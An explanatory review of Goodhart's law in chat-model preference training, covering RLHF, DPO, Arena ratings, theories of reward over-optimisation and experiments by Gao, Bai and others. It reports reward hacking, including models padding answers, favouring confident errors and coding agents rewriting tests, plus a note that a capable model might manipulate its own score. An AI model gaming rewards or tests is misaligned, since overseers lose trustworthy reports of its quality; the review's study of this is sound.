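# Goodhart's law in preference-based training, evaluation and publication incentives

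## What Goodhart's law says, and how chat models are trained and scored

Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure loses its value as a measure once people optimise for it. It is named after Charles Goodhart, a British economist who was writing about the money supply in 1975. Researchers now apply it to chat models, the language models behind products such as ChatGPT. The *target* is what a developer or user wants from a model, such as correct and useful answers. Nobody can measure this directly or check millions of answers for it, so developers rely on a *proxy*, an easier measure that stands in for the target, such as a score from another model or a vote from a website visitor. They train models on some proxies and advertise them with others, so the law can apply more than once to the same product.

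### A remark about money

In the early 1970s central banks wanted to hold down inflation but could not control it directly, so many tried to control the quantity of money instead. Each country tended to choose whichever measure of money had until then moved most steadily with national income. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down. In a recollection that a central-banking blog reposted as *Goodhart's law* (2018), Goodhart acknowledges that an oil shock and a property boom would have done some of the damage anyway. Oddly, though, the breakdown looked worst for the measures that governments had chosen as targets.

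Goodhart was then an adviser at the Bank of England. Britain had changed its system of monetary management in 1971, and his 1975 paper *Problems of Monetary Management* (reprinted as Goodhart, 1984) described the new system as difficult to run. The law comes from a sentence in that paper, quoted in Central Banking's *Lifetime achievement* profile of Goodhart: "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once people put pressure on it "for control purposes".

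The economist G. R. Steele (1999), in *What is Goodhart’s Law?*, explains the mechanism with wedding rings. Ring sales in April correlate with weddings in June, and perhaps with births a year or so later. But if a government restricted ring sales to reduce births, couples would marry without rings. Robert Lucas made a similar point about economic forecasts and proposed modelling how people will respond to a new policy as a solution. Steele finds Goodhart's version gloomier.

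Goodhart calls his law a "humorous, throwaway line" that rested on limited observation and no deeper analysis. He adds that people change their behaviour to meet a target, but the authority that set the target also wants to be able to announce success, and so has a reason to overlook manipulation. This matters for chat models because the company that trains a model to raise a score is often the company that publishes the score.

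The best-known version of the law came later, from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, who wrote in a 1997 article on British universities that "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". FORRT's *Goodhart's Law* entry, in a glossary of open scholarship, traces those words to page 308. Strathern cited Hoskin (1996), who had given the law as "every measure which becomes a target becomes a bad measure" in *The 'awful idea of accountability'*. Their "target" is the number people aim at, or the proxy in the terms used here for chat models. Both versions are stronger than the original, since Goodhart wrote only that a regularity will *tend* to collapse.

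The American social scientist Donald Campbell reached much the same conclusion about public statistics. He argued that the more weight officials give a number in their decisions, the greater the pressure to corrupt it and the more it distorts the work it was supposed to monitor. One of his examples was a school programme in Texarkana that paid contractors according to pupils' gains on a test, and the contractors responded by teaching the answers. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018), which separates several formal types of such failure, notes that Campbell arguably had the idea before Goodhart.

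### How a chat model is made

A chat model begins as a base model, which has learned only to predict the next word from a vast amount of web text. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) gives an example from a large base model made by Meta. Given the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was", the model outputs George W. Bush, then continues with text about the governor of Florida, an executive order and the calendar for 2009. Lambert has trained several well-known open models at Hugging Face and the Allen Institute for AI.

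The first stage is *supervised fine-tuning*. Developers collect questions with good answers and train the model to predict the answers word by word, so that it learns to reply instead of rambling. OpenAI's 2022 InstructGPT recipe, which set the pattern for the field, used about 10,000 examples. Tülu 3, an open recipe that Lambert and colleagues published in 2024, used about a million, most of them written by other language models.

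The model can now answer, but it hasn't yet been trained on which of two acceptable answers is better. Developers add this information with *preference data*, records of which of two answers to the same prompt a person or a model preferred. These records don't include the reason for the choice.

In *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), developers first use these pairs to train a *reward model*, usually a copy of the fine-tuned model altered to output a single number for any answer. Then the chat model writes answers to new prompts, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm adjusts the chat model to make high-scoring answers more likely. InstructGPT's training used 33,000 prompts for the reward model and 31,000 for the reinforcement learning. Developers usually subtract from the score a penalty for *KL divergence*, a measure of how far the trained model's output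 probabilities have moved from those of the starting model. Without a constraint like this, the chat model can start producing strange text that scores well.

A May 2023 paper introduced *direct preference optimisation* (DPO), which does without the separate reward model. DPO trains the chat model directly on the preference pairs, raising the probability of each preferred answer relative to the rejected one. This leaves fewer parts that can fail, and by the end of 2023 DPO had become the usual choice for open models. It still relies on a proxy, but the proxy is now the preference pairs instead of the reward model's score.

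Leading models in 2026 go through many more stages than this, including heavy reinforcement learning on tasks that a program can check, such as mathematics problems with known answers. Preference training is still the stage that shapes tone, layout and length, which no program can check in this way.

### The formula behind the scores

To turn choices between pairs into numbers, developers need a rule that connects scores to preferences. Nearly all of them use the Bradley–Terry model. Give answer A the score *a* and answer B the score *b*; then the probability that a judge prefers A is

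P(A preferred to B) = e^a / (e^a + e^b) = 1 / (1 + e^−(a − b))

Only the difference between the scores matters, so adding the same constant to every score changes nothing. If A scores one point higher, the formula predicts that it will be chosen about 73% of the time. Training a reward model means adjusting its scores until they fit the recorded choices. For each pair, the algorithm computes a loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that the formula gives to the answer the judge chose. If the chosen answer was ahead by one point, the loss is 0.31. If it was behind by one point, the loss is 1.31, and the algorithm makes a larger adjustment to raise its score relative to the other answer's.

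Arena, a public site formerly called Chatbot Arena and then LMArena, applies the same formula to whole models. A visitor types a prompt, reads answers from two unnamed models and votes. The site then finds the set of model scores that best fits all the votes. Its scale comes from chess ratings, on which a lead of 400 points means odds of ten to one, so that a lead of D points gives

P(win) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

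For a 100-point lead, 10^(−0.25) is 0.562, so the expected *win rate*, the share of comparisons in which a model's answer beats its rival's, is 1/1.562, or 64%. For a 10-point lead, the same formula gives 51.4%. Headlines about first place often rest on gaps closer to 10 points than to 100. At 10 points, the leading model can expect to win about 51 of a hundred votes, and chance can easily produce a larger difference than that. Leaving ties aside, two models that met only each other would need about 4,600 votes before the usual 95% margin of error shrank to the size of a 10-point lead, compared with about fifty for a 100-point lead.

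The formula also raises A's score by the same amount whether A won a vote by being right or by looking tidier.

### What the scores cost, and what they stand in for

Developers use proxies because measuring the target is expensive, starting with the collection of preference data. Lambert says a typical smaller contract with a data vendor costs about $500,000 and runs for six weeks, with the early batches used largely for calibration and partly discarded. Most academic groups cannot afford such data, which requires a budget of $100,000 to $1 million. Labels from a language model are far cheaper, and open projects have relied on them since 2023, while the leading companies still guard their human data as a competitive advantage.

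| Score | Time and money | Target it stands in for |
|---|---|---|
| Reward-model score | Preference data first, at the prices above if people supply it; then one quick pass through a model for each answer | What users would prefer in daily use |
| Benchmark result (a fixed test with known answers) | Expert labour once, to write and check the questions; computing time for each later run | Ability across a whole field, such as programming |
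| LLM judge (a language model that scores answers or picks the better of two) | One more model call for each answer or pair, with no people to wait for | The verdict of a careful human reader |
| Public vote | No wages, since visitors vote for nothing; a wait for thousands of votes | The satisfaction of users at large |

Developers can check cheap scores constantly, and a score they check after every training run influences the model far more than one they check twice a year. The LLM judge is also the least direct measure of whether an answer was useful. It is a proxy for a human reader's quick choice between two answers, which is itself a proxy for usefulness. When developers use one language model to produce preference data and a similar one to score the final model, the same preferences can influence both training and evaluation.

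### Over-optimisation and overfitting

Training can go wrong in two ways that are easy to confuse. One is *overfitting*, in which a model memorises its training examples and then does badly on new ones. The measure is right, but there is too little data. The standard way to detect overfitting is to test the model on examples held back from training.

*Over-optimisation* is training past the point where a higher proxy score still means a better result on the target. Here the measure itself is wrong. Lambert writes in *Over Optimization*, a chapter of the same book, that the reward usually climbs throughout the training run, while the quality of the answers in real use improves for a time, peaks and then falls. A model may learn to write long, confident answers that score well without being more helpful, or to repeat a rare word that the reward model overrates by accident. Held-out data does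 not reveal the problem. Lambert notes in *Lecture 9* of an accompanying course that the reward rises on the validation set too, because the model has become better at earning reward. Only a different measure, closer to the target, can show that something is wrong.

Both faults can occur in the same system. If a reward model overfits its preference data, it becomes a wrong measure for the chat model that trains against it. More data would help in that case, but more data from the same labellers would not help if they were choosing longer answers because those answers looked more thorough.

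Proxies are still useful. Early in the run, the proxy and the target rise together, which is why preference training works at all.

### From good style to a marketed win

Lambert also describes how over-optimisation runs through the chat-model business, in a sequence that begins with users rightly wanting good style. *Beyond "Just Style"*, an appendix to Lambert's book, objects to the old jibe that RLHF is "just style transfer". The way a writer presents information affects what readers take from it, which is how a retelling of familiar history such as *Sapiens* can become a bestseller. Lambert's example among chat models is Llama 3 Instruct, a 2024 Meta model. It did very well on Arena, and most people agree that this was because it was more succinct and cleverer in manner than its contemporaries. Lambert argues that if training makes a model more enjoyable to use, users have gained something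 whatever the benchmarks show, and that seems right. A gain in style is a distortion only when people mistake it for a gain in something else, or when it leaves the user worse off in some other way.

Training tends to produce something cruder, which Lambert calls *chattiness*, meaning long answers with heavy use of lists, bold text, headings and emojis. This happens because people who compare answers quickly often find the longer one more thorough and trustworthy, and developers train the model to match the average labeller.

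Lambert prints two answers to the question "What is reinforcement learning from human feedback?", both from the 70-billion-parameter version of Tülu 3. The first, from the model after supervised fine-tuning only, is four paragraphs of plain prose, a little under 300 words in total. It covers what the method is, why hand-written rewards are hard to get right, what human trainers add and what the difficulties are. The second comes from the same model after a version of DPO that controls for length, but at about 550 words it is still nearly twice as long. It has two paragraphs of prose, a numbered list of five points, a bold heading for applications with four bullets, and another for challenges with four numbered points. Each of the thirteen list items opens with a bold label.

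Lambert judges that the two answers contain similar information. The longer one is easier to scan and explains how a system can infer a reward function from pairwise comparisons, which is central to the method and barely covered in the shorter answer. It also discusses recommendation systems and game playing at length, which the question did not call for. A reader could reasonably prefer either. One pair of answers cannot show how often the extra length is useful, but it does show how much preference training can change an answer's presentation while leaving the facts mostly the same.

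Developers found that preference training brought massive gains on tests such as AlpacaEval and MT-Bench, in which an LLM judge grades answers to everyday requests. The same models did not gain in proportion on Arena, which Lambert considers harder to game. Arena is also a proxy, though a better one, and Lambert says its voters like long answers. Too much preference training can also damage other skills. Lambert quotes a note from Alibaba's Qwen team that DPO brought "improvements in human preference evaluation but degradation in benchmark evaluation". This damage is avoidable, since the DPO stage in Tülu 3 raised mathematics and coding scores as well as chattiness. Starling Beta, an open model from March 2024, climbed ten places on Arena with longer answers that Lambert thinks did help readers.

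From the autumn of 2023, a run of papers reported small models with remarkable scores on the automatic chat tests, some of them above GPT-4, then the strongest model available. A paper needs a striking score, and a cheap automatic judge that favoured long answers could produce one. Lambert regards these results as *narrow wins*, gains on one or a few tests that do not carry over to general use, and calls the published scores "anywhere from misleading to meaningless". His main evidence is that hardly anybody went on to use the models. That is suggestive, but people drop small models for many reasons, including the release of a better one a month later. Testing the same models on tasks their makers had not chosen would provide firmer evidence.

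## Theory: when optimising an imperfect measure stops helping

Over-optimisation has several causes, and a correction for one may not help with another. Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish four types of failure, which they call regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial.

In the *regressional* type, the proxy is the target plus noise, so selecting for high scores also selects for noise that raises the score. Suppose a reward model scores an answer partly on its quality and partly on an unrelated style. The top-scoring answers will tend to be good and to have the favoured style, so on average they will be worse than their scores suggest. Manheim and Garrabrant consider this unavoidable with any inexact measure.

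In the *extremal* type, the proxy works over the ordinary range and fails outside it. Labellers might compare answers of 100 to 400 words and rightly prefer the longer ones. A reward model fitted to those choices may then score a 2,000-word answer higher still, even though most readers would give up before the end. This type of failure can occur because the fitted relationship was too simple or because the true relationship changes beyond some point. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares the regressional type to interpolation and the extremal type to extrapolation, and treats the extremal type as harder to anticipate.

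The *causal* type arises when the proxy and target are correlated, but raising the proxy does not raise the target. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) uses answer length as its example. Informative answers tend to be both longer and better, so a reward model may learn to reward length. Padding an answer then raises its score without improving it, even if the padded answer is of ordinary length.

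In the *adversarial* type, someone with different aims exploits the proxy. A company that wants first place on a public ranking can tune its model to the voters' tastes. A capable enough model might also manipulate its own score, though the 2022 paper describes this as unlikely for the models in its experiments. By 2026 the possibility was less remote. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) includes coding agents rewriting tests in its catalogue of failures.

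### Quality plus an independent style term

The regressional case is simple enough to work through. Suppose that quality and style vary independently across answers, each following a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and that the proxy is their sum. An answer scores 2. Quality and style account for equal shares of the variation in scores, so each gets half the credit, and the answer's expected quality is 1. In general,

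expected quality = score × Var(quality) / (Var(quality) + Var(style))

If the standard deviation of style doubles, its variance rises to 4. Quality then accounts for a fifth of the variance in scores, and the expected quality of an answer that scores 2 falls to 0.4.

The scores are inflated, but a higher score still means a better answer on average, and optimising further never does harm. *Embedded Agency* calls this the easiest type to beat ("just use Bayes"), which here means shrinking every score by the formula above. That corrects the developer's expectations, but shrinking all the scores by the same fraction doesn't change their order, so it does not recover the quality lost to noise.

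Style and quality may be correlated. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, allow for this while keeping both normally distributed, and prove that expected quality still rises without limit as the proxy score increases, provided that quality varies more than the error does. They call this "benign" because the proxy loses its value as a measure without doing harm. Among the top answers, scores bunch closely together while quality still varies, so the correlation between score and quality falls towards zero. A developer who looked only at those answers might conclude that the score had stopped working, even though it was still selecting good ones.

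Without the condition on variances, a higher score can predict lower quality. If style has a variance of 4 and a covariance of −1.5 with quality, an answer that scores 2 has an expected quality of −0.5, which is below average. But the developer could have predicted this, because such a proxy correlates negatively with quality from the start. When all the variables are jointly normal, expected quality is a linear function of the score, so a proxy that helps at first will stop helping only if the variables are not jointly normal.

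### How a rare bad answer can take over

In RLHF the developer maximises the expected reward minus β times the KL divergence from the starting model, where β sets the strength of the penalty. This problem has an exact solution:

new probability ∝ old probability × exp(reward / β)

Gans (2026), in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*, derives the formula in a few lines. At the optimum, moving a little probability from one answer to another cannot improve the objective. So reward − β × log(new probability / old probability) must be the same for every answer. Solving for the new probability and rescaling so the probabilities sum to 1 gives the formula.

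If one answer's reward is 0.1 higher than another's, training multiplies the odds of the first against the second by exp(0.1/β), which is 2.7 when β is 0.1 and about 22,000 when β is 0.01. Training can make a rare answer common if its reward is high enough, but an answer with zero probability under the starting model stays at zero.

Gans illustrates the danger with a model that can give only three answers to a prompt, A, B and C. The starting model gives A and B 49% of the time each and C the remaining 2%. Their true quality, meaning the probability that the answer is acceptable, is 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4. The reward model puts 60% of its weight on quality and 40% on a spurious feature, such as lavish formatting, on which the answers score 0.2, 0.3 and 1.0. The rewards are therefore 0.62 for A, 0.48 for B and 0.64 for C, so the worst answer has a slightly higher reward than the best.

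Gans goes directly to the limit as β approaches zero, where the model always gives answer C. Two intermediate values of β show how the model's behaviour approaches that limit.

| | A | B | C | Mean reward | Mean quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 49% | 49% | 2% | 0.552 | 0.743 |
| β = 0.05 | 89.2% | 5.4% | 5.4% | 0.613 | 0.857 |
| β = 0.005 | 31.0% | under 0.1% | 69.0% | 0.634 | 0.555 |

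At β = 0.05 the training works, because it nearly eliminates B in favour of A and the growth of C does little damage. At β = 0.005, C's small reward advantage of 0.02 multiplies its odds against A by exp(0.02/0.005), or about 55, which more than overcomes A's initial lead of 24.5 to 1. Mean reward keeps rising as β falls, but mean quality peaks at about 0.86 when β is near 0.035 and falls below its starting value once β drops below about 0.008.

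In the starting model, reward and quality are highly correlated, at 0.88. If C's formatting score is reduced from 1.0 to 0.9, its reward drops to 0.60, just below A's, and the starting correlation rises only slightly, to 0.91. But no amount of optimisation now does harm, and A ends up with all the probability.

This happens because, as the penalty weakens, expected quality changes (per unit of 1/β) at a rate equal to the covariance between reward and quality *among the answers the model currently gives*. A good correlation in the starting model therefore guarantees only that the first steps will help. Once the model almost never gives B, it chooses mostly between A and C, and the reward ranks those two in the wrong order.

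### Why a guarantee is hard to get

Ideally, a proxy could never rise while the target falls. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) worked out how strict this requirement is in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*. They call a proxy *hackable* if it and the target rank at least one pair of policies in opposite orders. A policy is a rule for choosing actions. A chat model is a policy because it assigns a probability to every possible reply.

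One example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. The owner values the three rooms equally, but the proxy reward counts only the attic and the bedroom. If the robot can't partly clean a room, this proxy is safe, because a plan that earns more reward is never worse for the owner than one that earns less. A proxy that counts only the attic is hackable, because cleaning the attic alone earns more than cleaning the other two rooms, which the owner would prefer.

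Even the safe version fails once the robot can act at random. A robot that cleans only the attic, and only half the time, has an expected proxy reward of 0.5, while one that always cleans just the kitchen gets 0. Their true values to the owner are 0.5 and 1, so the proxy ranks them in the wrong order. Skalse and colleagues prove more generally that when the available policies include a continuous region, as they do if the robot can choose its probabilities freely, an unhackable proxy must either rank every policy exactly as the target does or treat them all as equal. The proof assumes a finite environment and rewards that depend only on the current state and action. A chat model's probabilities also vary continuously, so a reward model that ranks policies even slightly imperfectly is hackable in this sense.

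A developer who only has to choose from a fixed list, such as ten finished models, is in a better position. Skalse and colleagues show that useful unhackable proxies exist for finite sets of policies. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects a condition in that theorem. The policies, represented by how often they visit each situation, must not all lie on one line. Two policies always do, and a proxy can only rank them in the same order as the target, in the opposite order or equally, so no useful simplification is possible.

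Skalse and colleagues concede that hackability may be too strict a standard. A proxy can count as hackable just because it undervalues an excellent policy that training would never have found. They note that a robot learning to wash dishes is unlikely to solve climate change, and that hackability is "far from a guarantee of hacking". *Correlated Proxies* (2024) proposes a more practical definition, in which a proxy that correlates with the target under some reference policy is hackable only if maximising it gives a worse result than the reference. Gans's example is hackable even by this definition, since quality falls from 0.743 to 0.4. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) shows that a proxy can avoid this, by proving that its repaired reward function cannot do worse than the reference in this sense.

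### What happens to omitted features

Some proxies leave out things that users care about. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, model a world with several good attributes and limited resources, so that once the resources are fully used, increasing one attribute means reducing another. Reducing an attribute that is missing from the proxy doesn't lower the proxy score, so the optimiser reduces it to increase the attributes that the proxy includes. If the process converges, every omitted attribute ends at its lowest possible value.

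Their example is a recommendation system whose designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. The total value is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100. The designers reward only revenue and engagement, which are easier to measure. Suppose the system starts with 1 each for the rewarded attributes and 7 each for the others, a total of 16. As it shifts resources evenly towards the rewarded pair, it reaches 5 for all four, and the total rises to 20. Further optimisation brings the rewarded pair to about 7.1 each and the others to zero, and the total falls to 14.1. The proxy, which is the sum of the rewarded pair, rises throughout, from 2 to 10 to 14.1.

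Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove that the loss can be arbitrarily large if the omitted attribute can fall far enough. The main condition is that no feasible gain elsewhere can make up for an unlimited fall in one attribute. For chat models, the reader's time is plausibly a fixed budget of this kind, since every paragraph of reassurance delays the useful part of an answer. A model's abilities are less like a fixed budget because early training can improve accuracy and layout together, so the theorem becomes relevant once those easy gains have run out.

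### Errors too large for the KL penalty

In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) show when the KL penalty fails to protect against errors in the reward model. They treat the reward as true utility plus an error, and ask how quickly errors become rarer as they get larger. In a *light-tailed* distribution, such as the normal, the probability of an extreme value falls at least exponentially as the value grows. In a *heavy-tailed* distribution it falls more slowly than any exponential, so enormous errors are less rare.

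If the reward model overrates some answers by 1,000 points, a model that gives such an answer to one prompt in a hundred gains 10 points on average. With an error of a million points, one prompt in 100,000 is enough for the same gain. The KL divergence from the starting model is roughly the new frequency of these answers times the logarithm of how much more frequent they have become. When errors are heavy-tailed, this logarithm grows more slowly than the errors do, so the divergence shrinks towards zero while the average gain stays at 10. A model can therefore get arbitrarily high reward while remaining almost identical to the starting model and being no more useful.

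This proves that such models exist but does not show that training will find them. Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that ordinary training with a fixed β would increase both the reward and the KL divergence, and perhaps utility as well. They also note that a bounded or light-tailed reward prevents this failure.

If utility and error are independent and both light-tailed, expected utility rises without limit as β falls towards zero, assuming that utility has no upper bound. In the example with equal variances for quality and style, expected quality at the optimum is 1/β.

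This result depends heavily on the independence assumption. Kwa and colleagues describe a proxy whose error averages zero at every level of quality, but which is noisy for answers of middling quality (between −1 and 1) and exact for all others. The highest scores then come almost entirely from middling answers with large positive errors. As the developer raises the threshold, expected quality does not keep rising. Kwa and colleagues give its limit as 0. The calculation gives 1, the top of the middling band, but this does not change the conclusion.

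Kwa and colleagues also looked for heavy tails in two open reward models, using 30,000 random strings of text and 16,000 strings from a Llama chat model. The scores mostly looked light-tailed, with one ambiguous case. They then searched for strings with extreme scores, but a model that used the best one 1% of the time would gain less than 0.03 in average reward, at a KL divergence of about 13. This is decent evidence against the catastrophic case for those two models, but it doesn't explain why over-optimisation occurs in training experiments. Kwa and colleagues suspect that in practice error and quality are not independent.

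Majka and El-Mhamdi give an example of how much this dependence can matter. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) had linked harmful optimisation to heavy-tailed error, assuming that error was independent of the goal. In the newer paper's example, the error is heavy-tailed and tends to be largest when quality is lowest. Pushing up the proxy then drives quality to its minimum, and does so faster when the tail is lighter. Depending on the tail, doubling an already high threshold on the proxy can divide expected quality by 4 or by 16. A developer therefore has to know which answers have the large errors, as well as how heavy the tail is.

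### When optimisation stays harmless

Gans proves that if the reward equals quality, training at any β does not lower expected quality. The same argument works for any reward that rises whenever quality does, so a reward model with the wrong scale is still safe to optimise if it ranks outputs correctly.

For a proxy that gets some of the order wrong, *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* (2026) gives an exact condition. It concerns a simpler kind of training, in which the model learns to imitate only those of its own attempts that succeeded. Developers often replace true success with a proxy, such as a score above some threshold. For one round of such training,

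gain from the proxy / gain from true success = alignment × √(relative influence)

Alignment is the correlation between how much better than average the proxy rates each available action and how much better than average the true criterion rates it. Influence measures how strongly the choice of action affects the chance of success, and relative influence is the proxy's influence divided by the true criterion's. If alignment is 0.5 and relative influence is 4, the proxy works exactly as well as the true criterion. This could happen when almost every attempt passes the true test, which gives the model little to learn from, while a stricter proxy separates the attempts more sharply. Any positive alignment makes a round of training on the proxy worthwhile, but that round changes the model and may also change the alignment.

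Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, study the path that training takes rather than its end point. In policy gradient training, the standard method for RLHF, the direct push on an answer is proportional to its current probability times its advantage, which is its reward minus the model's current average reward. This makes two kinds of error mostly harmless. An answer with a reward below the starting average will generally not gain probability, so errors in how far below it falls hardly matter. An error on a very improbable answer has almost no effect over a limited period of training, because the push on that answer is weak.

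That second result is compatible with Gans's example, in which a rare answer takes over, because Gans describes the optimum that training would eventually reach, while Shang and colleagues describe a run of limited length. The highest starting probability their theorem allows shrinks exponentially as the run gets longer. Stopping early is therefore a protection separate from the KL penalty.

Some reward model errors even help training. Suppose a model gives a bland but passable answer 40% of the time, with an advantage of 0.1, and an excellent answer 1% of the time, with an advantage of 0.5. The direct push on each answer is its probability times its advantage, which is 0.04 for the bland answer and 0.005 for the excellent one. Training can concentrate probability on the bland answer and stay there for a very long time. A reward model that wrongly gave the bland answer a low score would get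 the model to the excellent one sooner. Shang and colleagues prove this for a simplified model with a single prompt and exact gradients, and find the same in controlled experiments.

### The size of the error and the turning point

A developer cannot use these results to calculate how large the error is in a real reward model, or how far training can go before quality starts to fall, because the formulas include quantities that can only be obtained by measuring the target. Finding the best β in the three-answer example required knowing the true quality of C, and a developer who knew that would not need the reward model.

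Checking a sample of answers by hand can miss the one that eventually takes over. If experts read 50 answers from Gans's starting model, there would be a 36% chance that none of them was C. In a real chat model, the answer that eventually takes over might be one in a million at the start. The usual tests of reward models aren't reliable enough either. Shang and colleagues adjusted the standard accuracy measure to account for which errors do harm. The adjusted measure generally predicted a language model's performance after RLHF better, but the correlation could still be weak. To find the turning point, researchers have to train models past it, further than they would want to go in a product.

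## Training experiments: what a model learns from a reward model

Human labels are too expensive for researchers to measure the target throughout a training run, so in 2022 Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton of OpenAI used a second reward model in place of human labelers. Later experiments have reused the experimental design from their paper, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*.

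### A reward model in place of people

Gao and colleagues used the reward model from InstructGPT, which has 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), as their "gold" reward model, treating its scores as the truth. They built 100,000 comparisons between pairs of answers to a prompt, counting the answer with the higher gold score as preferred. They kept a tenth of the comparisons for testing and used the rest to train smaller proxy reward models, from 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a chat model of 1.2 billion parameters against one proxy at a time, recording both the proxy and gold scores but using only the proxy score in the optimisation.

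They did this with reinforcement learning, which changes the chat model itself, and with *best-of-n sampling*, which leaves it alone. In best-of-n sampling the model writes n answers to a prompt, and the researchers keep the one with the highest proxy score. A larger n means more optimisation, and the KL divergence depends only on n:

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

With natural logarithms, choosing from 1,000 answers gives a KL divergence of 5.9, and choosing from 60,000 gives 10.0.

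One of the prompts was a riddle: what is full of holes but still holds water? Out of 10 answers, the proxy's top-scoring answer was "A sponge", with a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. Out of 100, it was a sentence about a tornado, with a proxy score of 0.90 and a gold score of −0.34. Out of 30,000, it was a definition of a pothole, which the gold model scored slightly above the sponge. Scores on a single prompt are erratic, and the last result also shows that the gold model is not very reliable on riddles. It is called "gold" only because the experiment treats its scores as correct.

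### The shape of the curve

Averaged over many prompts, the proxy score kept rising while the gold score rose, levelled off and fell. Gao and colleagues fitted a formula to the gold score for each method:

best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

R is the average gold score minus the starting model's average, in units of the standard deviation of gold scores. The distance d is the square root of the KL divergence. The coefficient α sets how fast the gold score climbs, and β sets how strongly the curve bends downwards. Both have to be estimated separately for each method and each reward model. (This β has nothing to do with the weight on the KL penalty, which usually goes by the same letter.)

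The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/2β, where the score is α²/4β, and returns to its starting level at twice that distance. If α is 1 and β is 0.2, the peak comes at a KL divergence of 6.25, which takes about 1,400 answers per prompt. Losing the whole gain would take a KL divergence of 25, or about 200 billion answers per prompt. Best-of-n sampling therefore can't go very far past its peak in practice.

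Reinforcement learning can move a model far from its starting point because each step starts from the model that the previous step produced. In these runs, the KL divergence from the initial model grew roughly with the square of the number of steps. The curve for reinforcement learning peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1), where d is the square root of the KL divergence, and the gain falls back to zero at about 2.7 times that distance.

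Gao and colleagues found these formulas by trial and error rather than deriving them. The best-of-n formula has better support, because they chose it using data up to n = 1,000 and then successfully used it to predict scores up to n = 60,000. The reinforcement learning formula can't be right near zero, where its slope is infinite.

Two findings by Gao and colleagues complicate the use of KL divergence to measure how hard a developer has optimised. Reinforcement learning produced a much larger KL divergence than best-of-n sampling for the same improvement, so a "safe" value for one method is a poor guide to what is safe for the other. Adding a KL penalty also did not improve the gold score at any given KL divergence. It only made training settle earlier, so the developer could have got the same result by stopping sooner. The second finding is a little disappointing because the penalty is central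 to the theory of RLHF, but they warn that it may depend on their training settings.

### Larger reward models and more labels

With larger reward models, the peak was higher and further out. In the reinforcement learning runs, one value of α fitted reward models of every size, and only β fell as size grew. The coefficients followed roughly logarithmic trends, so each tenfold increase in parameters changed them by a similar amount.

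More labels also helped, but only above a threshold. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance, which gives a loss of 0.693 on held-out pairs. Adding new comparisons helped much more than repeating old ones. The loss was 0.686 after one pass through 2,000 comparisons, 0.684 after four passes through the same 2,000, and 0.655 after one pass through 8,000 different comparisons.

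Gao and colleagues could not find a clean formula for the effect of the amount of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) propose one in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*. They used a gold reward model of 70 billion parameters, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion, and up to 300,000 comparisons on prompts from Arena. For each proxy, they found the highest gold score reachable with best-of-n sampling at any n. This peak grew in line with √(log M), where M is the number of comparisons.

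This growth is very slow, since going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises √(log M) by only 40%. Aouad and colleagues also derive the same form from a simplified model in which the gold scores of possible answers are independent draws from a normal distribution. In that model, the gain is at most a constant times the square root of the smaller of the KL divergence and (roughly) log M. They conclude that developers should increase the permitted KL divergence with log M. For best-of-n sampling, this means choosing among about twice as many answers when the number of comparisons doubles.

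The evidence that the peaks grow slowly with M is stronger than the evidence for an exact formula. For the smallest proxy, √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in the peaks and log M explained 99.0%. With noise that changed about a third of the labels, log M fitted that proxy very slightly better. Growth proportional to M or √M fitted much worse in every case.

Developers can also collect new labels during training. Gao and colleagues used their curve to estimate that replacing the reward model k times, at equal distances along the way, would raise the gold score by β × d × log k. They assumed that α and β stay the same in every round and did not test the prediction.

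### Splitting human preference data in two

An experiment with a simulated judge can measure only the errors that the proxy makes in copying that judge. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments do not measure the further gap between the labels and what people want. They mention a robot hand that learned from human feedback to look as though it was grasping a ball. A gold reward model trained on the choices of hurried readers might likewise give padded answers higher scores.

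Anthropic had run a test with human labels a few months earlier. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), Yuntao Bai and colleagues split their preference data in half and trained a separate reward model on each half. They trained chat models against one, the *train* model, and used the other, the *test* model, only to check the results. The two reward models' scores agreed closely at first, but after about 150,000 training samples the train model's scores were higher.

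Lambert rightly presents this as an example of over-optimisation, but the test catches only errors that one reward model picked up from its own half of the data. If both halves contain the same bias, both reward models will learn it and their scores will rise together. Bai and colleagues say the experiment is inconclusive for this reason.

The comparisons probably shared biases, because at one stage about 20 workers had supplied some 80% of them. Bai and colleagues did not expect these workers to check facts, and found that they often preferred answers with broken web links. The workers agreed with Anthropic's researchers only about 63% of the time.

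The reward models also tended to favor confident errors. The researchers wrote two replies to a request for help understanding American presidential elections. One admitted to not knowing and suggested a web search. The other explained the elections fluently but made mistakes, including giving the total number of electors as 270 (there are 538). The reward models scored the second reply much higher. Answers written by people were unlike anything in the training data, so this result shows more about what the reward models would score highly than about what the chat models had learned to write.

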